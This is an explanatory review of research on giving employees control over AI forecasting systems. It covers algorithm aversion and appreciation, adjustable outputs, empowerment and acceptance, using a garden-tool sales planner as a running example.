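# User Control, Employee Empowerment and the Acceptance of AI at Work

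## What does it mean to give people control over an AI system?

User control over an AI system is any power that the person working with it has to change what it does, what it produces or whether anyone uses it. Interest in the subject grew because organisations install automated systems that perform well, but the intended users often ignore them. This is well documented in forecasting. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use forecasting algorithms, although those that did made fewer forecasting errors. A common remedy is to give users some control. Whether this works depends a good deal on which kind of control they get and on what counts as success.

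Suppose a sales planner at a garden tool company estimates every month how many units of each of a hundred products shops will order. The factory schedules production from her estimates. The company then installs a system that forecasts the same numbers from past sales, prices and the weather.

An employee given an AI sales forecasting tool may be free to decide whether to use it at all or keep working from her old spreadsheet. If she does use it, she may also have process control, which is a say in its inputs and settings, such as which years of sales data go in, whether a month of floods counts as normal, and how fast the forecast should react to a new trend. Outcome control is power over the number that comes out. She can raise a forecast of 4,000 rakes to 4,300, or override it by discarding it and entering her own figure. Experiments in which people may adjust a forecast are about outcome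 control.

Employees can also have control over fixing a system and over the decision to adopt it. If a data feed stops, or somebody changes a product code and the forecast for rakes drops to zero, the planner might diagnose and fix the fault herself, or she might file a ticket and wait for a specialist. Researchers have studied this choice in job design among factory operators for decades. Worker voice is the influence that employees have, individually or collectively, over whether and how a technology is introduced. The planner may have sat on the committee that chose the software, or she may have learned of it from an email.

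Saying that users have control means little without specifying what they control, because a firm can grant one of these powers and withhold the rest. It can let planners edit every number without having consulted them about the purchase, or consult them for months and then lock the output. The powers also differ in what they require of planners. An override takes a few seconds, but sensible changes to the settings require some grasp of how the model works, and repairing faults takes training and access rights that most planners don't have.

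### Acceptance, uptake and appropriate reliance

After a few months the firm will want to know whether the system is a success, and it can measure at least three things. Acceptance is the planner's willingness to use the system and her satisfaction with using it, but it does not show whether she is wise to use it. Uptake is the measured share of people who use the system, or of decisions in which they use it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

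Uptake can rise while the quality of decisions and the user's satisfaction fall, as an invented example shows. Suppose the system has the better figure for 80 of the hundred products and the planner has the better figure for the other 20, because she knows about a promotion or a lost customer that is not in the data. In the first month she follows the system on 70 of the 80 and on 5 of the 20. Uptake is 75 per cent, and she has picked the better figure 85 times (70 plus 15). Her manager then demands a written reason for every override, and she stops overriding. Uptake rises to 100 per cent, but she now picks the better figure only 80 times, and she is probably less satisfied too. The same rule could improve the decisions of a more sceptical colleague. If he had followed the system on only 40 of the 80 and on the same 5 of the 20, he would have picked the better figure 55 times, and giving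 up his overrides would raise that to 80.

An edit button could have the opposite effect, making the planner like the system more but depart from its recommendations more often. Or she might trust the system so much that she stops checking it. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. A planner with this bias can follow every recommendation and report high satisfaction while the factory makes rakes for a customer who has gone bankrupt.

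Experimental data also show that people's attitudes toward AI can differ from their choices about using it. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) pooled 286 effect sizes from 46 experiments and found that people's neutral appraisals of AI did not carry over into choosing it. The experiments were about tourism, where customers can usually go elsewhere more easily than employees can. Even so, a firm that surveys its planners and finds no hostility to its software can't assume they use it.

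### Two senses of empowerment

Managers who hand over control often describe it as empowerment. *Taking Stock* (Spreitzer, 2008) separates two meanings of that word in the research on work. One is structural empowerment, in which the organisation passes decision-making authority down the hierarchy, along with the information, support and resources that people need to use it. The authority has to fit the job, so a factory worker gains power over how and when to do the work, but usually not over company strategy.

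The other sense is psychological and concerns what the employee believes about her position. It has four parts. Meaning is the fit between the work and her values. Competence is her belief that she can do the work skillfully. Self-determination is her sense of choice in starting and regulating what she does, such as her methods and pace. Impact is how much she can influence outcomes at work. In *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace*, Spreitzer (1995) developed a twelve-item questionnaire, with three items for each part, and tested it on two samples. The analysis supported treating the four parts as distinct components of one overall sense of empowerment.

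Having authority does not reliably make people feel empowered. In her later review, Spreitzer notes that some employees have every structural tool and still feel disempowered, while others lack the tools and act as though they had them. Seibert, Silver and Randolph (2004), in *Taking Empowerment to the Next Level*, likewise found that a work unit's "empowerment climate" is empirically distinct from psychological empowerment. The planner's override button, for example, gives her authority over the output. But if nobody has explained how the system arrives at its figures, she may doubt that she can tell a bad forecast from a good one, and her sense of competence may fall as her formal power grows. Spreitzer's review also reports that any single empowering practice has only a marginal effect, and that larger gains come from practices that reinforce one another, such as authority combined with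 training and open information. Those practices did not involve AI, but the finding is a reason to be careful about treating an override button alone as empowerment.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the case for user control starts from algorithm aversion, which means choosing human judgement over a better-performing algorithm, typically after seeing the algorithm err. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula. The paper tested ordinary statistical models, which are very different from current AI systems.

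In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory took the role of admissions officer and used application files to predict how real MBA students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The study first randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no practice, or fifteen practice rounds with feedback on their own forecasts, the model's, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten further predictions, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. The choice applied to all ten, and participants could not adjust the model's forecasts.

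People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The result held in all four studies that varied what participants saw, including one with a different task (ranking American states by airline passengers) and one in which the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error in the student task and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters perform, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one study that difference was not statistically significant.

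Dietvorst and colleagues trace the effect to people reacting more strongly to a model's mistakes than to a human's. Seeing the model forecast lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a human forecast lowered confidence in the human in only one. Inflated expectations may contribute. In the largest study, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have got 2. Participants also believed that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Most of those who had equal confidence in both forecasters still bet on the human, so stated confidence doesn't fully explain the aversion.

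Participants were reasonable to doubt the model, but wrong to think their own guesses were safer. In the first study, the model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. By the payment rule, even the model missed more than eight times in ten.

Four years later came a result that seemed to point the other way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and varied only the label, so that some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

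weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is told 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, which counts as a weight of 0.5. Among the 202 participants in that task, the average weight was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from a human. For forecasts of song rankings, the averages were 0.37 with the algorithm label and 0.21 with the human label. For predictions of whom a stranger would find attractive, they were 0.38 with the algorithm label and 0.26 with the human label, although 119 researchers asked to guess the outcome had on average predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

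The two papers conflict less than their titles do. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had the people in Dietvorst's control groups, who also tended to prefer the model or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any performance record, 88 per cent of participants picked the algorithm over another participant, and 66 per cent picked it over themselves. New users' goodwill thus seems fairly common but fragile. The planner might well welcome the system in January and drop it after it makes mistakes in March.

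People who appreciate an algorithm's advice don't necessarily rely on it appropriately. When Logg's team told participants that the algorithm's advice combined 314 people's estimates, they would have been most accurate if they had adopted it almost entirely, but they moved about a third of the way toward it. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and on three forecasting questions they were less accurate than laypeople who had received the same algorithmic advice. Three questions are weak evidence about experts in general, but an experienced planner has more in common with those professionals than with someone guessing weights online.

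### What the 2025 meta-analysis adds

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors, tries to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. It covers 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Where both conditions held, the average preference for AI was d = 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere people preferred humans, with d = −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). The statistic d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

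The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* splits the evidence into four groups. These are the figures after the removal of eight outliers, with the range in which about 80 per cent of new, comparable studies should fall:

| Perceived capability of AI | Need for personal treatment | Average d | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| High | High | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
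| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The top row applies to the planner, since MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's future sales as an example of a task for which people prefer AI. Yet the interval in that row includes negative values, so a new study of such a task could easily find aversion. Appreciation was also stronger in people's reported attitudes than in their behaviour, which is again the gap between acceptance and uptake. None of the included articles is later than 2022, so the data largely predate the spread of AI chatbots. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes on consumers and found a mild average aversion (d = −0.21). They describe such resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artefact of research methods.

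The framework only partly reconciles the 2015 and 2019 papers. Coders rated each decision context for capability and personalisation, but both papers used the same context, the airline task. The papers differed there in whether participants had watched the model fail. Seeing errors may lower a system's perceived capability, and the fall in confidence that Dietvorst's team measured is consistent with this, but ratings of contexts cannot test it.

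The designs also differ in how much control participants had. In most of Logg's experiments, participants made the final decision and could combine the advice with their own view as they liked, while Dietvorst's participants had to let the model make all of their paid forecasts or none. Perhaps some of those who rejected the model would have used it if they could have corrected it. For the garden-tool firm, that possibility raises several questions, and a yes to one doesn't answer the others. If the planner may change the forecasts, will she use the system more? Will the factory get better forecasts? Will she still be able to forecast without the system in five years' time? And who should be allowed to change the forecasts: the planner, her manager or the engineers who maintain the model?

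## Does letting people adjust an AI's output make them more willing to use it?

In most experiments, people are more willing to use an AI's output if they can adjust it, at least when the alternative is an output that nobody may change. The evidence starts with *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the sequel to the 2015 paper on algorithm aversion. In it, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the idea that if people reject a model because they can't tolerate errors they have no way to prevent, letting them adjust its forecasts might make them willing to use it. They reasoned that even small adjustments could be enough, and that limiting users to these would keep the forecasts close to the model's and reduce the damage from bad corrections.

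In all three main experiments, participants predicted how real American high school seniors had scored on a standardised maths test. They gave each answer as a percentile (a student at the 60th percentile scored higher than about 60 per cent of test takers). They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject, family's socio-economic status and number of friends who were not going to college. A statistical model, built from the records of thousands of seniors, made its predictions from the same nine facts. The researchers told participants that thoughtful analysts had built the model and that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants therefore knew the model was imperfect, but unlike many people in the 2015 experiments, they had not seen it make mistakes.

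Pay depended on accuracy. In the first experiment, participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, and those with an average error above 25 received no bonus. Someone who used the model's forecasts unchanged would have earned $2 if the model performed at its advertised accuracy. The two later experiments, which ran online, used the same scale but paid a tenth as much.

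### How much adjustment people need

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, with 288 people whose average age was 22. One group had to use either the model's forecasts, unchanged, or their own for all 20 students, and only 32 per cent chose the model. In another group, people who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76 per cent chose it. In a third group, they could overrule the model completely, but for only 10 of the 20 students, and 73 per cent chose it.

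The remaining participants were given no choice of method. They saw the model's forecast for each student and entered whatever number they liked. On average, their forecasts were 8.18 percentiles from the model's. The group with the fixed model also had to make their own forecasts without seeing the model's, and these were 18.66 percentiles away. Seeing the model's forecasts seems to have brought people's forecasts much closer to the model's. Those who had chosen the model under one of the restrictions stayed even closer (4.71 percentiles away with the 10-point limit, 5.29 when they could overrule ten forecasts), but they may have had a higher opinion of the model to begin with.

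All the groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not. Dietvorst's team attributes this to how often people used the model. People in the group that could not adjust it were no worse at forecasting than the others, but they used the model less often.

The second experiment, with 816 people on the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, tested how small the permitted adjustment could be before people lost interest in using the model. When people could not adjust its forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use it. That rose to 71 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. Differences like those among the last three figures would arise by chance about four times in five.

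Being able to adjust forecasts by up to two percentiles can improve them very little. Even if a participant had moved every forecast the full two percentiles in the right direction, the average error would have fallen only from 17.5 to 15.5, which is in the same pay bracket. On average, participants also used only part of their allowance. Those allowed to move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5.00, those allowed 5 moved them by 2.61, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.33.

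People who think they know something the model doesn't should be more willing to use it if they can adjust it, because in theory an adjustable model is never the worse option when they can leave its forecasts alone. But then allowing larger adjustments should attract more people than allowing smaller ones, and it hardly did. People seem to want some control without caring much how much. The researchers did not test a limit of one percentile or twenty, and they concede that either might have changed the result.

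### What happens after people have used the model

In both of those experiments, people decided before they had any experience of the model, whereas a planner decides again every month after seeing what went wrong. The third experiment, with 818 people online, was closer to her situation because it had two rounds of ten forecasts. For the first round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups: half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

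Participants rated the method before they learned how they had done. Those who could adjust its output were clearly more satisfied with it than those who could not, and limiting the adjustments made no detectable difference to their satisfaction. They were only slightly more confident that the method had performed well, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Participants then learned their average error and their bonus, and chose whether to use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or an adjustable version of the model in the second round. More than 80 per cent of every group chose to keep using the model in some form, including the people who had had to accept it unchanged. Most chose the adjustable version. But 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round now chose the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not.

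Dietvorst's team mentions in a footnote that a lack of feedback may explain the result. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made none themselves in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own performance. They may have gone into the second round with a higher opinion of their own judgement than people who had made forecasts. The result may therefore not show that people who have had control learn to do without it.

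In the second round, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.90 percentiles on average and people who used the model alone by 18.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.25, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.50. Participants chose their own methods, so these averages may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly assigned which adjustable version people were offered, and those offered the limited version made smaller errors than those offered the free one.

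The first round gives the cleanest comparison between adjusting a model and having to accept it, because participants were randomly assigned. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts beat those who could adjust them freely by a statistically significant margin, and those who could adjust them within limits by a trivial one. In this task, adjustment improved results by getting reluctant people to use the model. When participants could not refuse the model, being able to adjust it made them happier but did not improve their forecasts.

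### The same effect with another person's forecasts

Study S5, a supplementary experiment in the 2018 paper, changes how the paper's other results should be read. Its 2,014 participants chose between their own forecasts and those of another source, which was either the model or a past participant with no special expertise. The researchers described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Half the participants could adjust the other source's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, and the rest could not adjust them at all.

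The right to adjust raised the share choosing the model from 46 to 69 per cent and the share choosing the other person from 21 to 41 per cent. In both cases, the odds of acceptance (the number who accept for each one who refuses) increased by a factor of about 2.6, so the effect does not appear to be specific to algorithms in this experiment. Dietvorst and his co-authors suggest that people are more willing to commit to any imperfect source if they can modify what it gives them.

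The participants were also more willing to accept the model than the other person, with or without adjustment, although they had heard that the two were equally accurate. For many of them, the objection was to giving up their own forecasts. If that holds at the garden-tool company, the planner might object just as much to a locked forecast from a colleague at head office, and being able to edit it might make her more willing to accept it too. Her use of an editable system would then be poor evidence that she has stopped distrusting software.

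### Do the results hold up?

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the comparison with a different task and registered their plan before collecting data. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept 280 after attention checks. Participants predicted how many bikes a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, using the temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time and type of day. Demand averaged 190 bikes and could reach 1,000. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bikes, and participants knew this.

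As in the original study, participants made a single choice that covered 20 predictions. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47 of 92 (51.1 per cent) chose to use them. Among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes, 65 of 88 (73.9 per cent) did. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

Four years earlier, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) had found much the same in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a study of 157 German students who forecast the price of an artificial share, which averaged €100. Of the students offered a fixed forecast, 44 per cent used it, compared with 69 per cent of those who could adjust it by up to €5. The second group moved the forecasts by only €2.11 on average. A third group could instead choose how heavily the algorithm weighed market sentiment, one of its inputs, and 58 per cent of them used its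 forecast. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result and that influence over the inputs is not enough. Their data don't support so firm a conclusion, because with about 50 people in each group, 58 per cent is not clearly different from either 44 or 69 per cent.

Across all these experiments, between 68 and 76 per cent of people chose an adjustable algorithm, whatever the task and however small the adjustment. The share choosing a fixed one varied more, from 32 to 51 per cent, so the gain from adjustability depended mainly on how unpopular the fixed version was. The gain was more than 40 percentage points in the first laboratory experiment, which had only about 70 people in each group, and between 21 and 25 points in every other one. The lower range is the better guide to what a new study would find. Roughly three people in ten turned down even the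 adjustable version.

Other researchers have had less success. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, reran the experiment on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They only partly confirmed the benefit of outcome control, and they warn that such studies are hard to reproduce with online crowds. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that letting people customise a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust in it. This is only limited evidence against the other results, because people may well use a system more without trusting it more. In the 2018 experiments, people's confidence in their forecasting method also barely changed.

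Letting people adjust the output also has a smaller effect when they have less to object to. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave the test-score task to 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants chose between a recommendation from the model and one from another person, rather than between the model and their own forecasts, and knew that the two sources were equally accurate on average. They picked the model 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept the recommendation as given, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust the recommendation from either source.

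In the Swiss experiment, adjustability tipped people slightly towards the model, even though it applied to both the model and the human source. This is not quite consistent with Study S5, where adjustability helped both sources equally. But everyone in the Swiss experiment had to receive a recommendation, so the experiment could not detect what seems to be the main effect elsewhere, which is that adjustability makes people less likely to rely on themselves alone.

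Managers may also be less averse to AI than the early experiments suggest. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, found very little aversion in two survey experiments on managerial forecasting. If a firm's planners already use the system, letting them adjust its output would do little to increase uptake, though the firm may have other reasons to allow it.

People also weigh control against other things they want from a system. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income and to say whether they would prefer an algorithm or a human expert to handle it. In the descriptions, either the participant had the final say or the investment went ahead automatically, and the expected return was either 3 or 21 per cent. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely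 the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

Giving people the final say over the algorithm's decisions raised the average answer from 3.49 to 3.99, while increasing the algorithm's expected return raised it from 2.57 to 4.97. The comparison favored returns, because few real choices offer seven times the return. A smaller difference in profit would presumably have made control look more important. After two further experiments, one with real money and one about dating, Schaap and colleagues conclude that people weigh control against benefits differently from one setting to another. The planner might accept a locked forecast if it were plainly far better than hers. The model in the 2018 experiments had no such clear advantage, with an advertised error of 17.5 percentiles.

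### Adjusting a forecast or understanding it

A firm that is reluctant to let employees change the output could try explaining it to them instead. Bohlen and colleagues built their experiment to compare the two. They used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

predicted rentals = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(humidity) + f₃(time of day) + …

Each f can be plotted as a curve, so a user can see from the temperature curve, for example, how much a warm afternoon adds to the forecast. Half the participants saw these curves before making their choice, and the other half saw nothing about how the model worked.

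The curves made little difference. The model was chosen by 63.9 per cent of people who saw them and 60.2 per cent of those who did not. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true effect of the explanation could be anything from a modest fall in uptake to a rise of nearly 18 points. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that explanation doesn't work, though it is good evidence that adjustment does.

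The average errors, in bikes per forecast, were as follows:

| What participants could do | Model's logic shown | Model's logic hidden | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the model unchanged or ignore it | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Adjust it by up to 50 bikes or ignore it | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| See every forecast and change it freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Participants with either kind of adjustment made significantly smaller errors than those with the fixed model. The people who saw the curves did somewhat better in every row, but that difference could be due to chance, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. Free adjustment did slightly better than limited adjustment in the bike experiment but worse in the 2018 paper. The difference in the bike experiment was not significant, and part of it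 probably comes from the design. Everyone in the bottom row saw the model's forecasts, while about a quarter of those in the middle row had declined to use the model and were guessing without it.

The average error in every cell is also well above the model's error of about 80 bikes, so most people would have done better to copy its forecasts. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions.

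The explanation may have failed because participants saw the curves once, before they knew they would have to choose, and because the curves showed how the model behaved in general without explaining any single forecast.

An explanation may also frustrate people who can't act on it. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), a study of interfaces for systems that suggest content, recommends pairing transparency with controls because transparency alone might make the user's experience worse. If the curves show the planner that the model is treating a month of floods as normal, but she can't correct the forecast, they mainly give her a reason to complain. In the bike experiment, though, neither explanation nor adjustment noticeably changed the other's effect on accuracy.

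### Professionals, longer use and generative AI

Nearly all the participants were students or online workers. They estimated strangers' test scores or the price of a fictional share, and they had no reputation to lose. Dietvorst's team wrote that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

The evidence that professionals are also reluctant to use algorithms is stronger than the evidence that letting them adjust the output overcomes this reluctance. The 2018 paper cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31 per cent used algorithms when making clinical predictions. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how a sample from West Point, the United States Military Academy, and the general public identified aircraft with advice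 from an algorithm. The West Point sample rejected correct advice at a rate of 44.4 per cent, and the public at a rate of 45.1 per cent. Military training apparently did not make people more willing to accept good advice, but the experiment did not test whether letting them adjust the advice would have.

A professional may also need more freedom to adjust a forecast than a student. A two-point allowance satisfied people who had no information about the students beyond what the model had. But if a planner has just heard that a chain of shops has cancelled an order for 2,000 rakes, being allowed to change the forecast by 2 per cent is no use to her, and she may find the offer insulting. Dietvorst and his co-authors accept that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks. Their experiments cannot show whether such limits would still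 make those forecasters more willing to use the algorithm.

The experiments were also too short to show how long-term use affects people's willingness to rely on a system. The bike experiment took about 20 minutes and the share-price experiment about half an hour. Even the two-round experiment of 2018 gave people just one report on their performance before they chose again. Someone who uses a forecasting system for a year will see it make dozens of memorable mistakes, which could make her less willing to use it. She will also find out how often her own corrections made the forecasts worse, which could make her more willing.

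All the models in these experiments produced a number. For generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, the available studies mostly record what people say they want. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked about system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves before the user types anything. It found that 78.9 per cent of participants liked the idea of having some influence over them. The most popular form of control, chosen by 20.2 per cent, was setting preferences without having to write the instructions from scratch. Some participants found unrestricted control too much, and one worried about how her changes would affect the quality of the output.

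*From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) reports that users felt more comfortable with AI suggestions that they could adjust, reverse or decline. Some also wanted to decide whether the AI intervened at all. *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey on recommender systems in which respondents were mildly positive about being able to change a result afterwards, though not all of them considered it a priority. These findings agree with the forecasting experiments, but they concern acceptance and don't show that the controls led anyone to use the AI more.

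The 2018 experiment would be hard to repeat with an ordinary chatbot, because anyone who gets a draft email from a chatbot can rewrite it, so there is no natural equivalent of the fixed model. Comparing adjustable and fixed output makes more sense for AI that acts without waiting for approval, such as a system that places the factory's orders itself. With that kind of AI, there is also more to control than the size of a correction. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) studies an assistant that decides for itself when to step in, and gives users separate controls over what it may perceive, how much initiative it may take and what kinds of support it offers. According to the paper, little is known about whether people treat what such a system may perceive and how far it may act as distinct boundaries.

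## Why would a small amount of control matter?

In the 2018 forecasting experiments, people who could move a model's forecast by only two points accepted the model about as readily as people who could move it by ten. This is surprising if people want control because it is useful, since a two-point change does little to correct a bad forecast. Control might make a system more acceptable for at least four reasons, some of which explain this result better than others.

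### Four possible reasons

The obvious reason is that people expect a system to make mistakes and want to be able to correct them. Dietvorst and his co-authors started from this idea. The planner at the garden-tool company knows that some of next month's forecasts will be badly wrong, and with a locked system she can't correct them before they go to the factory. If that is what bothers her, she should care a lot about how much she may change a forecast, because one that is off by 1,000 rakes needs a correction of about that size.

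People may also want to feel in charge of what they do, whether or not it improves the result. In self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, this feeling is a basic need, and people do better when they experience their actions as their own choice. A small amount of control could then have nearly the same effect as a large amount, provided it feels like a real choice. People should also be happier with a system they can adjust, even when their adjustments bring them no benefit.

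Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". People can feel this about things they don't legally own, such as a desk at work or a report they have edited. A planner who raises the rake forecast from 4,000 to 4,050 may come to see the forecast as hers and defend it in meetings. If so, the control matters because it lets her contribute to the forecast, and her feeling of ownership should grow once she has started making changes.

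Another, more practical reason is that employees will have to answer for the outcome. In the theoretical paper *Ripples of Change*, Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2022) argue that AI opens a gap between the control workers need and the control they feel they have. Workers need more control because they remain accountable for their results, sometimes legally, but handing tasks to AI makes them feel they have less. They predict that workers will change their own jobs to close the gap. For example, someone who distrusts the system on a critical task may redo the system's part herself. If accountability is the motive, a 2 per cent allowance should not satisfy the planner, because it would not protect her from blame for a bad forecast.

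The finding about size fits self-determination theory best and error correction worst. But each participant in that experiment saw only one limit, and whether two percentiles is generous is hard to judge without a comparison. A participant offered a choice between a limit of two and a limit of ten would probably have taken ten. People may well want to correct errors without working out how little a change of two percentiles can correct.

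A feeling of ownership does not easily explain why people chose the model in the first two 2018 experiments, because they committed to it before they had adjusted anything. They would have had to anticipate the feeling. Dietvorst and his co-authors also report that, after a round of forecasting, people who had been free to modify the model were more likely to believe that the algorithm was superior. Ownership might help explain this, though their extra practice at the task is another possible reason.

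Accountability can't explain much in the laboratory, where participants answered to nobody and could lose a few dollars at most. It could still matter a great deal in a firm, and it is the reason to doubt that employees would be as easily satisfied as the participants.

### Choosing the model instead of changing the forecast

If people simply want to feel in charge, a say in how a model is built should work as well as a say over its output. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the two in the study that partly confirmed the benefit of adjustable forecasts. Their new conditions gave people process control, which meant either choosing the training algorithm (the procedure that turns past data into a model) or changing the inputs (the factors the model takes into account).

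Letting people choose the algorithm reduced their aversion to the model, but letting them change the inputs did not. Giving them both outcome control and process control reduced it no further than giving them either one. In *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier workshop paper on this research, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) concluded that involving users in the process does not always lead them to rely more on the model.

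The result for combined control suggests that people need some control but gain little from more of it. Error correction doesn't easily explain this, since someone who can both choose the model and adjust its forecasts has more ways to avoid errors than someone who can do only one. But self-determination theory doesn't easily explain why the inputs condition failed, because choosing inputs is as much a choice as choosing an algorithm. Perhaps it didn't feel like one. A planner who picks one of three forecasting models can explain her decision to her manager in a sentence, but if she removes last year's rainfall from a list of variables, she may not know whether it made any difference.

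In the German share-price experiment, Gubaydullina and colleagues also found no clear gain from letting students reweight one input, although their groups were small. By contrast, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which control over the choice of model and its settings made users more satisfied and led them to change the forecasts less afterwards. The users did not always find the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst. A firm worried about planners editing too many forecasts might therefore benefit from letting them help choose the model.

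### Control and the feeling of responsibility

Online workers have no job that the model might change. In *Designing Collaborative Intelligence Systems for Employee-AI Service Co-Production*, Blaurock, Büttgen and Schepers (2024) asked employees similar questions, using written descriptions of AI systems rather than working software.

Their first experiment involved 309 people at a European bank, 185 analysts and 124 customer advisers. Each read about an AI system that would help with a typical task in corporate lending. In one version, the system asked for the employee's opinion along the way, explained its conclusions, let the employee influence its data and rules, and left the final decision to the employee. It also took over work that suits a computer, such as analysing large amounts of data, and learned from the employee's feedback. In the other version, these features were weak. On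 seven-point scales, people who read about the strong version rated the improvement in their service 1.33 points higher and their own responsibility for the outcome 1.99 points higher. All the features changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much of these differences was due to control.

The second experiment separated them. The researchers asked 345 HR professionals to imagine choosing the five best applicants for a job with help from an AI system that screened and ranked the candidates. The system had five features, each either strong or weak, which made 32 versions, and each participant rated four of them. The table shows the average change in rating, on 11-point scales, when a feature was strong instead of weak. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

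| Feature | Improvement in service | Felt responsibility for the outcome | Threat to the meaning of work | Willingness to follow the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process control | 0.42 | 0.72 | −0.27 | 0.34 |
| Outcome control | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.41 | 0.27 |
| Transparency | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.26 | 0.43 |
| Each side contributes its strengths | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.04* | 0.30 |
| System asks for the user's opinion | 0.05* | 0.09* | −0.09* | 0.13* |

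Both kinds of control made people more willing to follow the system's advice, even though control partly means being able to depart from it. The effects were modest, about a third of a point on an 11-point scale, and the difference between the two kinds of control was too small to mean much. Being asked for an opinion had no detectable effect on any outcome. This is some evidence that people want the power to decide, which being consulted does not give them.

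The largest number in the table is the effect of process control on felt responsibility, which Blaurock and colleagues define as a sense of ownership of the outcome. This fits the ownership explanation but doesn't prove it. The experiment varied the system's features, not the feeling of responsibility, so people may have been willing to follow the system for some other reason. In the accountability explanation, people want control because they are already responsible, whereas in this experiment control made them feel responsible. Both could be true, and they could reinforce each other.

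Employees may even value responsibility. Blaurock's team describes metro drivers in Paris who moved into management when automated trains took over their work. The new job was less repetitive, but the drivers complained that it was less meaningful because they were no longer personally responsible for their passengers.

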